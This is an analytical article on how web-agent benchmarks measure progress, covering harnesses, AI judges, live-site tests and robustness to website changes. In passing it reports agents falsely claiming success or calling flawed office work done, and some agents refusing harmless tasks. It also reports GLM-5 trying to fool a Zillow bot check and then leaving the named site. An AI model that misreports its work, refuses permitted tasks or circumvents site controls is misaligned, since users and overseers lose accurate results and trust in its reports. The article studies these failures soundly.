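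The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect, since the new model and the harness both made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, and that was on the public games, which seem easier. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on those games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones used for Astra. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on the unpublished games with the standard harness.

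ARC Prize says its standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the other harness measures how well a model works with the features its provider built for it. ARC Prize will now publish both scores. The 99.9% is more relevant to a developer who plans to use OpenAI's features, at least for tasks that resemble these games. The 62.7% is better for comparing companies' models, although an identical interface can still handicap some models more than others.

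OpenAI's launch table mixes scores from different harnesses. It lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. The GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from the standard harness, and the Opus 5 score matches the one that Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, cites as the model's current result. Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its harness. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if the result holds on the unpublished games, the difference in harness accounts for almost all of Astra's 70-point lead over Opus 5 in OpenAI's table.

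## Do high scorers succeed on live websites?

In early 2025, the most widely used live benchmark for web agents was WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 websites. OpenAI and Browser Use, a company that makes web agents, had both reported success rates near 90% on it. Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on their own 300-task benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people grading every run. OpenAI's agent, Operator, completed 61.3% of the tasks, and Browser Use's agent completed 30.0%. Claude Computer Use 3.7 came second with 56.3%. The other three, including SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored between 28% and 31%.

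Both benchmarks run on real websites, so moving from copied sites to the live web can't explain these drops. Online-Mind2Web had harder tasks and stricter grading.

### An agent that only searches

To find out how easy WebVoyager was, Xue and colleagues built an agent that types a query into Google, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It never uses a website's menus, filters or forms, but it completed 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, compared with 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. It completed nearly half of Online-Mind2Web's easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, but only 3% of the hard ones, which take at least 11.

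A test full of tasks that agents can complete with a web search is a poor measure of whether they can operate a website, even though someone who wants an answer may not care that it came from Google. Online-Mind2Web therefore starts each task on a named site, and Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search.

WebVoyager's grading was also too generous. Its AI judge reads the agent's final answer, and agents often claimed to have found things they hadn't. Browser Use's reported score came from this judge. Xue and colleagues didn't measure how much the tasks and the judge each contributed to the drop.

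### How WebJudge grades a run

Paying people to watch 300 runs for every new agent is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the run, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a set threshold.
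3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

The second step is needed because Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots. A judge given all of them exceeds its context limit, and one given only the last may miss an incorrect filter that the agent set earlier. WebJudge isn't given the agent's final answer, so a false claim in that answer can't affect its verdict.

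With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judging model, WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 85.7% of runs, but its success rates differed from theirs by only 3.8 points on average. The difference in success rates is small because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. For Operator, people passed 184 of 300 runs and WebJudge passed 175. Their verdicts matched on 83.7% of those runs, so WebJudge must have failed 29 runs that people passed and passed 20 that people failed.

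The judge wrongly failed about 16% of Operator's successful runs. If it made that mistake equally often with a perfect agent, the agent would score only about 84%. A similar judge in *StructAgent* (2026) also tended to be too strict. Out of 150 runs, it failed 14 successful ones and passed 7 unsuccessful ones.

### From 61% to 97% in just over a year

The first very high scores from large developers came in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, and *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a success rate of 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, up from 70.9% for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. GPT-5.4 worked from screenshots alone. The announcement doesn't name the judge. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 83.4% when it operated the screen through a plain harness, nine points below OpenAI's figure.

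In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.4 a terminal so that it could control the browser by writing programs. It scored 86.7% under WebJudge's default settings. Browser Use reached 97% with its own judge, as co-founder Müller describes in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*.

Yutori, another maker of web agents, first measured its Navigator n1.5 at 94.5%. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) later raised the score to 97.3%, after a human evaluation by the company Careerflow and the Ohio State University research group behind the benchmark. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists one agent with a higher score, Hark Handoff, at 97.67%.

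| Agent | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025) | 61.3% | People |
| Operator (2025) | 58.3% | WebJudge |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's figure | 92.8% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 with a terminal | 86.7% | WebJudge |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own AI judge |
| Navigator n1.5 | 94.5% | Yutori's own evaluation |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People |
| Hark Handoff | 97.67% | People |

In February, Jain (2026), in *Online Mind2Web*, claimed a score of 100% for an agent called Blink without explaining how it was graded. Careerflow describes reviewing Blink's runs and repeats the company's claim, but doesn't include Blink in its table.

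Tables that collect these scores contain mistakes and sometimes conflict. Careerflow's entry for ACT-2 repeats an older agent's scores at all three difficulty levels, apparently by mistake. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page gives 90% for TinyFish and 90.5% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, while Müller's table gives 81% and 86%. Both tables cite the developers' own pages.

### How much of the rise is real?

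Lenient judges can't explain most of the rise in scores, because scores also rose a lot when the type of judge stayed the same. The best score from human graders went from 61.3% for Operator to 69.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, 78.7% for Yutori's first Navigator and then more than 97%. Under WebJudge, scores rose 28 points from Operator to GPT-5.4. WebJudge marked about one in six of Operator's successful runs as failures, so an agent that scores 86.7% could be completing nearly every task.

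Rankings are more sensitive to the judge. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reports human and automatic scores for five agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked last with human graders, at 55.0%, but second with WebJudge, the automatic judge, at 59.3%. Different runs may explain some of this change in rank, because Yutori took the human score from Google and reran the agent for the automatic one.

A developer can have good reasons for building a new judge. Müller points out that WebJudge relies on screenshots, but newer agents also write code and extract data that never appears on the screen, and a screenshot-based judge may wrongly treat that data as made up. In *WebRetriever* (2026), a judge that also uses the requests a page sends to its server agreed with people on 97.0% of runs by three older agents, while WebJudge agreed with them on 87.0%.

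Browser Use's score is less reliable because the company also used its judge to develop the agent. It had the coding program Claude Code repeatedly change the harness, test it and study the failures. Each session ran 20 of these cycles, and many sessions ran in parallel. The biggest gain came from letting the agent write Python, and the rest came from fixing hundreds of unusual cases. This kind of repeated testing can produce adaptive overfitting, and it can also fit an agent to its judge's mistakes.

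Müller acknowledges the danger, and he spent most of his work on the merged changes rejecting fixes that suited only one task. The loop used only part of the data, and scores also rose on older datasets it had never used. He gives no figures for those gains, so outsiders can't tell how much smaller they were.

Human grading isn't a perfect check either. Careerflow charges developers $3,500 to review all 300 runs, so it depends on money from the companies it evaluates, although several reviewers look at each task. Careful graders also make mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that human graders had passed in another dataset, and rejected eight. In one, the agent was supposed to find a picture of a desktop screen but chose one of a phone screen.

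No neutral group has tracked the rise in scores from start to finish. HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page lists its own runs of 2025 models, but HAL has stopped adding new ones. The best result is GPT-5's 42.3%, though the same model scored only 32.0% with another harness.

The evidence favours a large, real improvement on these 300 tasks, but that improvement may not carry over to other live tasks. Yutori tested GPT-5.4 on Navi-Bench v2, its own set of everyday tasks on sites such as OpenTable and Craigslist, where a program checks the state of the page. GPT-5.4 scored 68.0%. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks that each span several websites, it scored 33.5% in a conventional harness and 60.1% in the terminal harness that Lu and colleagues built.

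### A real website and its copy

In these comparisons, both the tasks and the websites differ. Yutori also made a closer comparison in 2025 by writing similar tasks for the real Google Flights and for Noodle Flights, a simulated version. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Agent | Real site | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| Navigator | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.3% | 73.3% |
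| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.8% | 66.3% |

All four agents did slightly better on the real site than on the copy, and they ranked in the same order. Yutori had also trained Navigator by trial and error only on the copy, and Navigator's scores improved on both sites. Scores and rankings therefore seem to carry over well here. But this is only one website, and people can search for flights on it without an account or a payment.

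### Tasks that submit something

Most Online-Mind2Web tasks end when the agent has found something, such as full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The 153 tasks in ClawBench, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in April 2026, take place on 144 live websites and end with an order, a booking, an application or another submission.

Before any agent attempts a task, a person completes it, and the researchers identify the final request, which would commit it. They record the request's address pattern, its type and the information it must contain. The software uses these details to block that request when an agent attempts the task, while letting searches, logins and page loads through. It also saves the blocked request's contents for grading. In the 153 human runs, the software blocked every final request and nothing else.

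Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the agent's run by comparing it with the human's. All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

| Model | Success rate | Browser actions in a typical run | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 10.5% |
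| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.2% |

All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and at least one model failed each of the other 85. A person typically needed less than four and a half minutes per task.

GPT-5.4's 6.5% is far below its 83% to 93% on Online-Mind2Web. The model took only four browser actions in a typical run, and in at least half its runs the browser sent no requests, so it can't have loaded a website. In 85 of the 153 runs, the agent simply exited. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks because of their safety policies, which may explain some of these exits. A poor match between GPT-5.4 and OpenClaw may explain others. Whatever the cause, the score mostly reflects runs in which GPT-5.4 barely used a website.

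In Yutori's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 86.0% on Westworld, which simulates shops and travel sites where agents make purchases and bookings, so submitting forms doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. The model could also find things on live sites, but it almost never completed a ClawBench task. The likely causes are the harness and the obstacles that real companies place between a visitor and a submission.

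### Bot checks, unfinished runs and wrong orders

For a closer look at the strongest model, Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs. Some had more than one cause:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| A check that blocks automated browsers | 8 |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeated the same actions on a changing page | 3 |
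| Made up information for a form | 2 |

Bot checks and logins account for about half of these failures. In one run, a bot check on the property site Zillow required GLM-5 to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. GLM-5 held the mouse down for three seconds, tried sending fake touch signals, and correctly concluded that the check was designed to stop automated programs. It then moved to another rental site, although the task named Zillow, and submitted nothing.

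It's fair to count an agent that gets stuck this way as a failure, since the customer still has no apartment, but the failure is weak evidence about the model's skill, and better reasoning may not fix it. A site's owner could let the agent in, and an agent company can make its browser harder to detect. Müller lists "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" among Browser Use's improvements. Browser Use's paid service has a 16-point lead on the company's own 100-task benchmark, which the company credits to the whole system and not just a better model. Online-Mind2Web left out websites with strong bot protection, which is one reason its scores can be much higher.

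Zhang and colleagues interpret the runs that stopped before submitting as reluctance to take the last step, but their main example doesn't fit that explanation. Sonnet 4.6 was buying skincare products and had put both items in the basket. It was typing the street address when the record broke off mid-word, 173 seconds into a 30-minute limit, and its last message was about starting to fill in the form. A crash or a fault in the harness seems at least as likely as reluctance.

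Some failures were plainly the agent's. Sonnet 4.6 once accepted a food order as correct, but the request it sent lacked a required field and no order went through. However, the judge also criticised it for choosing a box of 20 McNuggets, even though the instruction was for "one 20 pc McNuggets". The judge had used the human's order of two boxes of 10 as the standard.

### What counts as a ClawBench pass

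Human reviewers also graded two of the eight models. They passed 53 of Sonnet 4.6's runs, and the AI judge passed 51. Their 93.5% agreement rate means that both passed 47 of the same runs, so Sonnet's score is fairly reliable.

Agreement was also high for GPT-5.4, at 85.0%, but all 130 agreements were on failures. People passed 13 runs and the judge passed 10, with none in common, which accounts for all 23 disagreements. The judge's verdict on any particular GPT-5.4 task is therefore unreliable, and a high agreement rate can hide this when most runs fail.

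Across all eight models, ClawBench's judge passed 215 of 1,224 runs, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111. At least 104 passes therefore came from runs in which it caught no submission. The rules allow this if the agent did all the required steps and was then blocked at an accepted stopping point. This makes the ClawBench success rate higher than the share of orders and applications that would have gone through.

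Version 2 has 130 newer tasks on 63 websites and stricter grading. An agent passes only if the software catches the right request and an AI judge then approves the request's contents. NAIL Group, the research group behind the benchmark, uses this combined result as the main score on its *ClawBench Leaderboard*.

In the latest table from Zhang and colleagues, dated 11 May 2026, the best agent sent the right kind of request in 63 tasks (48.5%), but the contents were correct in only 24 (18.5%). When it reached the final step, its most common failure was submitting the wrong information. This can be worse for a user than being blocked, for example when the wrong order arrives.

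It's unclear which agent this was. The May table lists it as GLM-5.1 in a harness called Hermes, and lists the same model in OpenClaw at 0 out of 130, with no intercepted requests. That looks more like a broken setup than a measure of the harness. The leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues host elsewhere lists the identical result of 24 out of 130 under another model, Owl Alpha, in OpenClaw. On ClawBench's download page, NAIL Group still gives 33.3% as the top score to date, so the public record doesn't show any progress the newest models may have made.

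### When users write the tasks

Researchers chose the tasks in all these benchmarks, but *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users set up a computer, open any files or websites they wanted and type their own task. Two anonymous agents worked on it in identical virtual machines. The user then watched both recordings, marked whether each agent had succeeded and voted for the better one. The ranking of 12 agents is based on 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, about three quarters of whom were paid participants.

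Some agents ranked differently in the arena than on Online-Mind2Web. Operator had beaten Claude 3.7 by five points on Online-Mind2Web, but arena users judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct 52.3% of the time and Operator 37.4%. Operator had also completed about twice as many Online-Mind2Web tasks as Claude 3.5, but it led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than two points in the arena.

| Agent | Arena rating | Votes | Judged correct |
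|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |

The ranks of CoAct-1, OpenCUA and GPT-5 are uncertain because each had at most 110 votes. A rating based on 108 votes has a standard error of roughly 33 points, so the 62 points by which GPT-5 trails Operator could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues cite GPT-5's low rank as a sign that strong general models don't always operate computers well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence for that because it ranks lower and has 377 votes.

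Wang and colleagues checked whether the arena's tasks had caused the reshuffling by sorting 1,000 of them by whether they resembled OSWorld's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups, while UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like tasks. The researchers conclude that fixed benchmarks overestimate agents because the agents become fitted to a narrow range of tasks. The split shows that rankings depend on the choice of tasks, but it doesn't establish overfitting, since an agent can be better at one kind of task for other reasons. The arena's tasks also include ordinary desktop work, so its results aren't specific to websites.

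### Office work in the browser

The strongest evidence that agents can now handle live web software comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026). The company tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, with the files in a real OneDrive folder. The agents saw only screenshots and could act only through the browser, for example by clicking and typing. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%.

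This score gives partial credit, based on a program's check of each item in the saved files. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks, so its full completion rate must be at least about 96%. It lost points only on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to separate the top models by their use of the browser, so it published the results instead of launching a leaderboard.

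Across all the models, 400 attempts finished with some points lost, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any problem. Misread numbers and words were the main cause of lost points. An office worker who receives a spreadsheet that looks finished has little reason to check it for a wrong figure. Lu and colleagues had found similar false reports of success on Online-Mind2Web and made their agent rerun its final program and check the result before it could finish.

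The office test is further evidence that agents can do more on live sites than read, because saving a spreadsheet to OneDrive changes data on a company's live server, just as placing an order does. But its agents started with the files in place and worked in three familiar programs from one company. ClawBench's agents faced 144 websites, and many had to get past a bot check, create an account or complete a checkout form. The office test's models are also much newer than those in ClawBench, whose latest table dates from May.

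The two results are compatible because the best agents can operate a complicated web program almost perfectly once they have access to it, but may still fail to get through an unfamiliar shop's login and checkout. Running Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ClawBench would show how much more of it newer models can complete. Measuring skill separately from access would also require some of the websites to let the agents past their bot checks.

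## What happens to an agent when a website changes?

Environment drift is change over time in the websites, software or tools that an agent uses. For example, a site's owner might move the search box, rename a button or add a step to the checkout. Someone who uses an agent for a year needs it to keep working after such changes. Their effect depends partly on how the agent perceives a page.

Some agents read a page's HTML, the code that defines it. Others read the accessibility tree, a text outline that browsers produce for screen readers. It lists each element's role and name, such as "link 'RecentChanges'", and leaves out most of the code. A third group works from screenshots. Some of these agents answer with the coordinates to click, while others get screenshots with a numbered box around each element and answer with a box's number.

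| Change | Example | Effect on an agent that reads text | Effect on an agent that sees screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The search box moves to the bottom of the page | The same line appears later in the outline | The box may be off the screen until the agent scrolls |
| Page code | A button gets a new internal name | The HTML differs, but the outline often doesn't | None |
| Content | A product sells out | The text differs | The picture differs |
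| Steps required | The search box opens only after a click on an icon | The box may be missing from the outline at first | An icon replaces the box |
| Pop-ups | An advertisement opens | Extra lines appear, and the blocked page may still be listed | The advertisement hides part of the page |
| Network faults | The server returns an error | An error message replaces the page | An error message replaces the page |

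Most redesigns combine several of these changes, and some also break the test. *WebEvolve* (Ge, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a student project at the University of Michigan, describes an agent that reached the shopping cart on a copy of Amazon but still failed, because the grader checked the page's address for the word "basket" and the copy used a different word.

### The same goals on six designs

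*TIMEWARP*, a benchmark by Ishmam and Marino, changes a site's design but not its data. It has an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news site modelled on the BBC's and a shop adapted from WebShop. Each site has six designs. The first five follow the history of web design from about 2000 to today, and the sixth is a plain, minimal version. One of the benchmark's 231 goals is to count the sound bars that cost less than $150, and another is to order the cheapest nuts and report the confirmation code.

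The designs also differ in how they work. On the oldest encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact matches. The modern news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the modern shop has pop-up advertisements. An average shop page has between 4 and 35 elements that a visitor can click or fill in, depending on the design. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every design, so the differences don't make the tasks harder for them.

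Ishmam and Marino kept 103 of the goals for testing and ran each agent three times on every design. Two of the models they tested can read both text and images:

| Model and input | Average | Worst design | Best design | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 24.3% | 20.4% | 27.8% | 7.4 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 23.0% | 19.4% | 27.5% | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 11.9% | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.8 |
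| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 18.3% | 15.2% | 21.7% | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshots | 11.0% | 7.4% | 14.8% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshots | 8.8% | 8.1% | 10.7% | 2.6 |

When given HTML, Qwen-3 VL 8B did best on the oldest design and worst on the modern one. When given marked screenshots, it did worst on the oldest design. Early web pages have simpler code than today's pages but are more awkward to look at.

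Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents that rely on images are more vulnerable to redesigns than agents that read text. The Qwen results support this strongly, but the Gemma results are less clear. The gap between Gemma's best and worst scores was almost the same with marked screenshots as with the accessibility tree, although its best score was twice its worst with marked screenshots and 1.4 times its worst with the tree. Plain screenshots gave the smallest gap, but the agent averaged only 8.8% with them, so its score couldn't fall much.

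### Training on a single design

To find out whether an agent that trains on a copy of a website learns more than that copy's layout, Ishmam and Marino trained small models on some designs and tested them on others. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, which reads the accessibility tree:

| Designs used in training | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
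| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design raised the model's successful runs on that design from 68 to 71 out of 309, a gain of one percentage point. On the modern design, which had the same articles and products, its successes fell from 58 to 30. A developer who tested only on the oldest design would have missed this loss. The loss also grew with each step from the first design to the fifth. Training on the modern design produced a small gain there and a loss of more than eight percentage points on the oldest one.

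Training on one design doesn't always hurt performance on others. Llama 3.1 8B completed less than 1% of tasks without training. After training on the oldest design, it scored 18.1% there and 7.1% on the modern one, so its new skills partly carried over. The Qwen model could already do some of the tasks before training, so its score had more room to fall.

After training on five designs, Qwen-3 4B scored 29.7% on the sixth, which it had never seen, 6.7 points more than without training. The variety of designs probably helped, since the scores are so even across them. But five designs also provide about five times as many examples as one, and Ishmam and Marino report that results kept improving roughly in line with the number of examples. To separate the two effects, they would have to train one model on many goals in a single design and another on fewer goals in five designs, with the same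 total number of examples.

The result didn't hold for every model either. Qwen-3 4B Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, scored 29.5% on the sixth design without training and 27.9% after training on the other five.

### Plans that don't depend on the design

Training on many designs is expensive if people have to record every example, because a recording of someone clicking through the 2005 shop is useless for the 2025 shop. The plan behind the clicks can stay the same. "Search for the product, open its page and check the colour" applies to both. Ishmam and Marino's method, TimeTraj, therefore collects plans from people and leaves the clicking to a stronger model:

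1. A model drafts a plan from the goal and the correct answer.
2. A person tries the task on one design and improves the plan, adding checkpoints but nothing that is specific to that design.
3. GPT-5, the teacher, carries out the plan on all six designs.
4. A grader discards the failed runs.
5. The small model trains on the remaining runs.

The teacher succeeded in 757 of the 768 training tasks. At each step it writes its reasoning, its current plan, notes on what it has found and its next action. The small model learns to produce all of this. After a redesign, the developer can run the teacher again with the old plans, and nobody has to record new examples.

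With all six designs in training, Qwen-3 4B's average rose from 20.4% to 37.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.7% to 27.0%. This gain depended on the teacher's reasoning, plans and notes. When Qwen-3 4B learned only the actions from all six designs, it scored 18.5%, slightly worse than without training. Adding the reasoning raised its score to 27.4%, and adding the plans and notes raised it to 37.7%. More designs alone didn't help, since a model that learned only actions from a single design had scored 19.5%.

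The method raised scores on every design but did not make them more even. Qwen-3 4B's gap between its best and worst designs grew from 4.5 points before training to 5.8 afterwards. Qwen-3 4B Thinking again did not improve, and its average fell from 28.8% to 27.4%.

The order of training matters too. When Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on the sixth design and then on the first, both models got worse at the sixth. They suggest the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier skills as new training changes the same connections. This would be harmless for an agent that serves one website, because the old design is gone. But an agent that serves thousands of websites must keep its skills on the others when one changes, so its developer would probably have to mix old examples with the new ones.

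### Do stronger models cope better?

The models in the *TIMEWARP* experiments have 4 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GPT-5's success as the teacher suggests that stronger models can operate all six designs. But GPT-5 was given a detailed plan and the correct answer, and the grader checks only the final answer for most goals, so this was not a fair test of how it would do alone.

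Other researchers have tested stronger models on changed interfaces. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, tested the mildest changes, which were cosmetic alterations to the desktops in OSWorld. It compared three runs on normal desktops with a set of one normal run and two on changed desktops. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, GPT-5's fell from 57.6% to 56.1%, and Kimi 2.5's rose slightly. Since a third of the runs in the second set were unchanged, Claude's loss on the changed desktops was probably about 4 points.

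Reliability fell more. The share of tasks that Claude completed in all three runs dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%, which is statistically significant, and GPT-5's share dropped from 45.4% to 41.6%. A user who depends on an agent for the same job every day would notice this more than the small drop in the average.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested harsher changes. The researchers built ten websites with 149 tasks. They tested eight models on an unchanged version of each task and six altered ones, giving the agents both screenshots and HTML. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, so they include partial credit.

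| Version of the website | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Redundant and misleading page code | 49.8% | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| Text resized, elements moved or rotated | 45.8% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| Clicks and typing fail at random | 46.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
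| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26.2% | 23.4% | 28.9% |

Graduate students in computer science passed every checkpoint in every version. In the version where 35% of actions failed at random, they needed an average of 10.3 steps instead of 7.0. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take about 10.8 steps (7.0 / 0.65), so they seem to have retried the actions that failed. The agents' scores fell by about eight points in the same version.

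The double-click rule hurt performance the most, but it was also the least realistic change, because very few websites need a double click. The agents adapted badly when a familiar action stopped working. Many kept repeating it, and in the worst case agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

The low scores on the unchanged sites are a reason for caution, because better agents might lose less when a site changes. GPT-5.2 took an average of 66 steps on tasks that people finish in seven, so the agents or their harness had serious problems before anything changed. The models' ranking was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 between their scores on the unchanged sites and their average scores on the altered ones, although Claude Opus 4.5 moved from fifth place to third.

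### Slow pages, interruptions and misleading labels

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) includes the newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It covers 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 kinds of disturbance. Each of the seven agents tried every task three times, with at most ten steps per run, and a task counted as completed if any run succeeded.

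All seven agents scored lower with the disturbances. The strongest, Self-Operating Computer with GPT-5.5, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The WebVoyager agent, which used the same model in a different harness, fell from 31.3% to 17.9%, so the harness made a much larger difference than the disturbances did. Two phone agents started at 40.0%, but one fell to 25.7% and the other to 8.6%. There were only 35 phone tasks, so the gap between those two final scores is six tasks.

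Wu and colleagues also measured the relative loss for each type of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|
| Timing, such as delays and interruptions | 35.3% |
| Meaning, such as misleading or contradictory labels | 26.7% |
| Behaviour, such as controls that respond unexpectedly | 23.1% |
| Appearance | 16.0% |

Changes to appearance caused the smallest losses, in line with the modest losses from cosmetic changes on OSWorld. Some of the loss from interruptions may come from the ten-step limit, since an agent that spends three steps closing windows has only seven left. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the limit, but they rarely waste a step.

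The disturbances also made the agents less safe. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided actions that the researchers had marked as unsafe in 98.6% of runs without disturbances, but in only 78.6% of runs with them.

Wu and colleagues' results on text versus image input differ from those in *TIMEWARP*, pointing in the opposite direction. Agents that click on screen coordinates lost relatively little performance when a page's appearance changed, while several that choose an element from the page's code lost more. One reason may be that Wu and colleagues changed the pages by editing their code, which could also confuse agents that read it. The agents differ in many other ways, and Wu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory. Neither type of input has proved generally more reliable when websites change.

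Agents that rely on screen coordinates can also fail when the display changes. *AndroidReality* (2026), a test of phone agents, reports that after a change in screen density, theme or orientation, agents often clicked where they wrongly expected a button to be. When nothing happened, they clicked the same empty spot again, in extreme cases dozens of times. Other agents closed an interruption correctly but then lost track of the original task.

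In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 65.3% of phone tasks in the original environment and 56.6% on average across nine kinds of anomaly. The drop ranged from almost zero to 15 points, depending on the anomaly. GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 42.8% to 32.7%, so the larger model lost a smaller share of its successes.

### Ordinary updates

These tests use deliberate disturbances, which may be harsher or more frequent than the changes a website's owner would make. Ge and colleagues instead ran Qwen3-VL-8B on four actual releases of Linkding, a program for saving bookmarks. The model completed 18 of 22 tasks on the oldest release and 19 of 22 on each of the three later ones. Several years of normal updates made almost no difference to its results, though the test covered only one small program.

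On a copy of Amazon, the model completed 289 of 300 tasks. All 11 failures came from changes to the steps required, and none came from moving buttons. On a copy of TikTok, several failures occurred because the harness couldn't find the magnifying-glass button in the page's code, even though the button was plainly visible. These are early results from one small model, and some of the failures came from mistakes in the test, such as the "basket" address.

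A cleaner experiment would change one page control at a time. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible. Its train site can show the same date field as a pop-up calendar, a browser's built-in date field or a text box, while the instruction and the grader stay the same. The effect of the control is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. The benchmark has 87 such variants, 82 of which change exactly one control. But its public leaderboard combines originals and variants in a single score, so it doesn't yet show which controls make agents fail more often.

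### When a page doesn't load

A website can also fail without being redesigned. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds such faults to existing benchmarks by placing a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between the agent and the website. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message or add a pop-up, all without changes to the agent's code or the benchmark's.

Kara and colleagues tested three agents, all based on GPT-4o, and in some runs added an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

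| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL, copies of popular sites | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

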